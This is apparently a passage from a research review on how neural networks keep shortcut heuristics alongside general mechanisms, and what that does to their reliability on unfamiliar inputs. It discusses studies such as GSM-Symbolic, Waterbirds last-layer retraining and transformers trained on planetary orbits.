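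Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters were already copying at the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps. The larger model learned to find labels by class later, by about 630 billion tokens of training, and the smaller one never did. At every checkpoint, removing 16 heads that detect repeated tokens made the models fail on the prompts with repeated labels. In the smaller model at step 10,000, for example, the right label's margin fell from +0.11 to −1.96.

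So the 7-billion-parameter model kept using the crude rule after a more general ability had appeared. This looks like a division of labour, but the published checkpoint measurements don't show whether copying also affects prompts with four different labels, or whether the later ability depends on the copying heads. There were only 30 prompts of each kind, and the larger model reached just 67% accuracy on the harder ones at 630 billion tokens.

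Larger models may also alternate between shortcuts and more general behaviour. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tracked OLMo3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 billion and 70 billion. One test reversed the labels in eight sets of texts, so that following the examples in the prompt and following familiar associations gave different answers. The models switched repeatedly between the two during pretraining, while their scores on common benchmarks remained stable. An OLMo3-32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalised better than one at 4.9 trillion.

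A single transition from shortcut to general mechanism would not produce this pattern. The models may keep both strategies in their weights, with small changes in training shifting the balance. The models could also partly lose a strategy and relearn it, since 400 billion tokens of training separate those two checkpoints. The answers alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but tracing the components behind each strategy through one of the hops might.

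A model's internals can also change well before its abilities do. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that OLMo-2-7B at first organises questions about people in a text by the person's name, and later by the order in which the text mentions people. The switch happens early in pretraining, before the model can use the order to find the answer. A study that starts when an ability becomes measurable, as the one on Pythia's arithmetic did, could miss such an earlier arrangement.

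Arithmetic is hard to study through ablations in small models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and found that accuracy on addition stayed near chance for most of pretraining, so ablations could not lower it much. Removing a handful of random components also substantially reduced accuracy on the tasks the model could do, which makes it hard to identify the components that matter.

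None of these studies establishes what happens to early heuristics in large language models. To find out, researchers would need to run the same swaps on conflict inputs at each checkpoint of a model that learns the ability well, including checkpoints from before it does. Arithmetic in a larger open model would be a good candidate, because researchers already know which neurons to follow and can generate as many problems as they need.

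## What surviving heuristics do to reliability on unfamiliar inputs

A network that keeps a shortcut can pass a large test and then fail after a small change to its inputs. The arithmetic is simplest for a division of labour. If the shortcut decides a share p of the inputs and the general mechanism decides the rest, then

accuracy = p·s + (1 − p)·g

where s is the shortcut's accuracy on the inputs it decides, and g is the general mechanism's accuracy on the others.

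Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.4 and that the shortcut and the general algorithm are each right 99% of the time on familiar inputs. Total accuracy is then 0.99, as it would be for any other value of p, so we can't use it to estimate how much the network relies on the shortcut. Testing on 10,000 examples would measure the accuracy very precisely but leave p just as uncertain.

Now the inputs change a little. The shortcut's accuracy falls to 0.30 and the general mechanism's to 0.95, which gives

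0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.12 + 0.57 = 0.69

The network's accuracy has fallen by 30 percentage points, and the shortcut accounts for almost 28 of them. The change in inputs can also alter p, the share of inputs that the shortcut decides. If p is 60% on the new inputs, accuracy falls to 0.56.

An overridden shortcut reduces the margin for error. In the invented program from earlier, tracing adds 6 to the score of the right number and copying adds 2 to a wrong one. If an unfamiliar input weakens tracing by 70%, tracing adds only 1.8, and the wrong number scores higher. If the general mechanism reuses part of the shortcut, an input that disrupts the shared part can make both fail.

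When a heuristic continues to handle the easy inputs, the general mechanism may never learn to handle them. The network can then fail on unfamiliar versions of the easy inputs before it fails on the hard ones. In the variable-tracing network, programs with an answer on line 1 were among the first it solved, but they were the ones that failed at unfamiliar lengths. A researcher who tested only the hardest programs at those lengths would have missed the failure.

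### When the general mechanism itself does not extend

A network may fail on unfamiliar inputs because even its best procedure doesn't work on them, so failure alone doesn't show that a shortcut has survived.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as able to combine known parts systematically. Each input gives some strings in an invented language, their translations into coloured discs, and a new string to translate. For example, if "dax" means a red disc and "dax blicket" means three red discs, the model should infer that "blicket" triples whatever comes before it. The model was trained on many such languages, but their rules always produced between two and eight discs.

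When Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions, the model failed outside a certain range. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or even once, so the length of the answer can't be the whole problem. It also failed when it only had to copy the answer from the prompt. In another experiment, they trained a model on rules shorter and longer than 4, but none of length 4, and it was unreliable at that length.

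The model was uneven on familiar rules too. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 random strings and varied which words stood for which colours. It translated 51 strings correctly under every assignment and 25 under none.

A shortcut tied to particular lengths could cause these failures, but they could also occur if the model had learned only a collection of patterns for the lengths it has seen. The experiments measured only the model's answers, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

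Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, found failures that solution length does not explain. They trained networks on 30 million examples, with solutions of one to nine moves, to find a sequence of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. The largest network solved 79.6% of an ordinary test set but only 55.3% of a set in which moves often hide or cancel each other's effects. It solved 54.3% of the problems in the second set with five-to-eight-move solutions, a length within the training range.

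When Qi and colleagues limited the interactions between moves, or gave the network all but the last move, its results returned to roughly the level of the ordinary test. This pattern could come from a network that guesses moves from the visible differences between the grids, or from one with a sound search procedure that can't keep track of enough interacting moves.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by using an interchange intervention on inputs that fail, such as a 12-line program for which the variable-tracing network gives the wrong number. If swapping the number on the direct copying route changes the answer, the shortcut determines the answer. If the answer stays the same, the error lies elsewhere, and the researcher can insert the right number at successive steps in the chain to find where tracing goes wrong.

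Even if the shortcut decides the answer, the general mechanism might also have failed on that program. One can check this by testing the mechanism on other inputs that are unfamiliar in the same way but don't involve the shortcut. Wu and colleagues' results allow this comparison, and their model stayed accurate on answers further down the program at the lengths where it failed on first-line answers. In the disc experiments, translating and copying both failed outside the trained range, so the model's behaviour doesn't suggest an intact mechanism behind a faulty shortcut.

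### Altered mathematics questions

Researchers often can't intervene on commercial language models, so they change the questions and compare scores. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, replaced the names and numbers with placeholders, and generated 50 versions of each. The new numbers stayed close to the original range, so the arithmetic was not much harder.

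GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on math questions with changed names or numbers, and found that new numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was higher than the typical score on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. One possible reason for the drop is that the original questions had leaked into the training data. A model could then answer some of them from memory, and a question with changed numbers would be a conflict input because the remembered answer would be wrong.

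These 21 results are weaker evidence than they appear, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If the original questions happened to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, most models would do better on them without having memorised anything.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much a model's score varied across the 50 sets of 100 questions, but this variation alone is poor evidence of a shortcut. The gap between the best and worst set was over 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points by luck, though the gap would be smaller if some questions were consistently easy and others consistently hard.

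Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 65%. Here is an invented example: "A library lent 14 books on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. Three of Tuesday's books were paperbacks. How many books did it lend?" The answer is 23, but a model that tries to use every number might subtract 3 and answer 20. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from problems in which all the information was necessary. The difficulty remained when the prompt included examples with similar irrelevant clauses.

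A rule such as "use every number" fits these errors well, but the scores can't show whether the models also had a general method that the rule outweighed or lacked one. The models, which include OpenAI's o1-preview, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not indicate how often current models make these mistakes.

A language model's accuracy may also depend on how probable the correct answer is as text, because learning to predict likely text could favour a familiar wrong answer over an unusual right one. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that models tended to do better on material that appeared more often in their training data. But this could also be because the models had more training on that material.

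A better test would keep the task the same and vary only the probability of the answer. For instance, a researcher could ask a model to reverse two lists of equally common words, one that becomes an ordinary sentence when reversed and one that becomes a jumble. If the model often wrote a sensible sentence instead of the jumble, its bias toward likely text would be overriding the instruction.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

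A model can also predict new examples almost perfectly and still fail when it must apply the same knowledge to a different task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

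They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to five samples of the predictions. It found five different formulas, all wrong, and some did not contain the distance at all. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies from the most similar known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

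They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That seems doubtful, because the five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, so there was no reason for the model to treat them differently. More likely, its predictions followed no simple formula, and the search fitted the errors differently for each sample. The experiment shows convincingly that the model did not apply Newton's law to the new task, but it is weaker evidence that the model used several separate heuristics.

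Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. Even when a reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. This suggests that the models had learned enough about the board to choose legal moves, but little else about it.

The orbit model may have failed partly because of how it received the planets' positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original set-up divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin a random starting code, so neighbouring positions began with unrelated codes. Even after training, the best linear readout of the codes explained only 86% of the variation in position. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly compute the distance that the law requires.

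Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When the networks had a long record of past positions, they fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it. When they could use only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of the gravitational force.

The simulations by Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so every orbit around the sun is an ellipse, and a model can solve the prediction task in general by fitting an ellipse and continuing it. If the original transformer learned something similar, it failed on forces because it had a general mechanism other than Newton's law, which would not require a shortcut to have survived. Planets that noticeably pull on each other would be the conflict inputs, since they follow Newton's law without staying on a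 fixed ellipse.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The prompt described the planet and its sun but did not identify the numbers as forces.

The problem is easy for anyone who recognises that Newton's law applies. The masses within one system stay the same, so multiplying a known force by the squared distance gives a constant that determines all the other forces. In the published example, the first two known values both give about 0.0212. Most of the models' predictions were still poor. The models must have seen Newton's law many times in training, so the test probably measured whether they recognised that it applied. Five solar systems are too few to support a broader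 conclusion, and newer models may do better.

### Scoring agreement and conflict inputs separately

The simplest way to expose a known shortcut is to report accuracy separately for inputs where the shortcut gives the right answer and inputs where it doesn't. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) does this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so it works as a shortcut.

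An ordinary network averaged 98.1% accuracy when each group was weighted by its share of the training data, but only 74.9% in its worst group. With this weighting, a network could get every mismatched image wrong and still average 95%.

Separate scores help only if someone knows which shortcut to look for. Kirichenko and colleagues mention networks that were supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. Someone would have had to suspect the tokens before sorting the images by them. Conflict inputs can also be rare, which makes their scores noisy. For example, the Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

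A conflict test on familiar inputs would also have missed the weakness of the variable-tracing network. On 16-line programs, the network was accurate whether or not the first-line rule gave the right answer. The programs it got wrong at other lengths were agreement inputs, because their answer was on line 1. A shortcut can therefore fail even where its rule gives the right answer, so researchers have to score agreement and conflict inputs separately on each kind of unfamiliar input.

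### Adding conflict inputs to training

When the training data include inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, relying on it increases the network's training loss. On variations of Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 38.4% when the background matched the bird in every training image, 73.8% when it matched in 95% of them, and 91.9% when it matched in half.

This remedy does not always work this well. In the parity experiments, some networks were less likely to learn the true rule from balanced data than from data that favoured the shortcut. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that a model trained on an even mix of rule lengths struggled to generalise at all. Their other model failed at the one length they had left out, so adding examples of one kind of failure may not fix the next. Someone who also trained the variable-tracing network on 12-line programs would still have to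 check whether it had learned to trace first-line answers or only where to find line 1 in programs of both lengths.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that has already learned the right features may need little new training. Kirichenko and colleagues replace only the last layer, which turns the features into scores for the possible answers. They train the new layer on a small set in which each combination of bird type and background is equally common, so the background no longer predicts the bird. A penalty on the weights helps reduce the new layer's reliance on unhelpful features.

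In an invented example, a waterbird's features add 2 to the score for "waterbird", while a land background adds 3 to the score for "landbird", so the network answers "landbird". If the new layer cuts the effect of the background to 0.3, the network correctly answers "waterbird" from the same features.

Something similar happens on Waterbirds. The network's scores for an image are approximately the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, so the two compete as in override. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, accuracy in the worst group rose to about 94%, even for the network trained only on images with matching backgrounds. That network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without the shortcut. However, it was pretrained on a large collection of photographs, so it may have already learned many of the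 relevant features.

The table shows the results on four datasets. The second column gives the feature that serves as a shortcut.

| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA: hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: relation between sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
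| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fell because they reflect the original mix of data, in which the shortcut is usually right. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut will fail in practice.

Retraining the last layer can't supply features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images of a handwritten digit above a second picture. When the digit always predicted the answer in training, the networks relied on it completely and got every image wrong in their worst group. Retraining the last layer could still recover good accuracy if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

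Training a new last layer also had a limited effect on networks that recognise objects by texture. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary network followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The fully trained network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 60.3% compared with 65.1% for the network with only a new last layer.

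Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining further, including on medical data, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but that the network remains susceptible to misleading correlations. A higher score on known conflict inputs therefore does not show that the shortcut is gone.

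Retraining the last layer is safer than deleting whole components that seem to belong to a shortcut, which destroyed most of BERT's ability to handle swapped sentences. But retraining suits networks in which both the shortcut and the better features reach the last layer. In the variable-tracing network, the number has to reach the final colon before the last layer can use it. If the copying route brings the wrong digit in a 12-line program and tracing never delivers the right one, retraining the last layer can't correct the answer.
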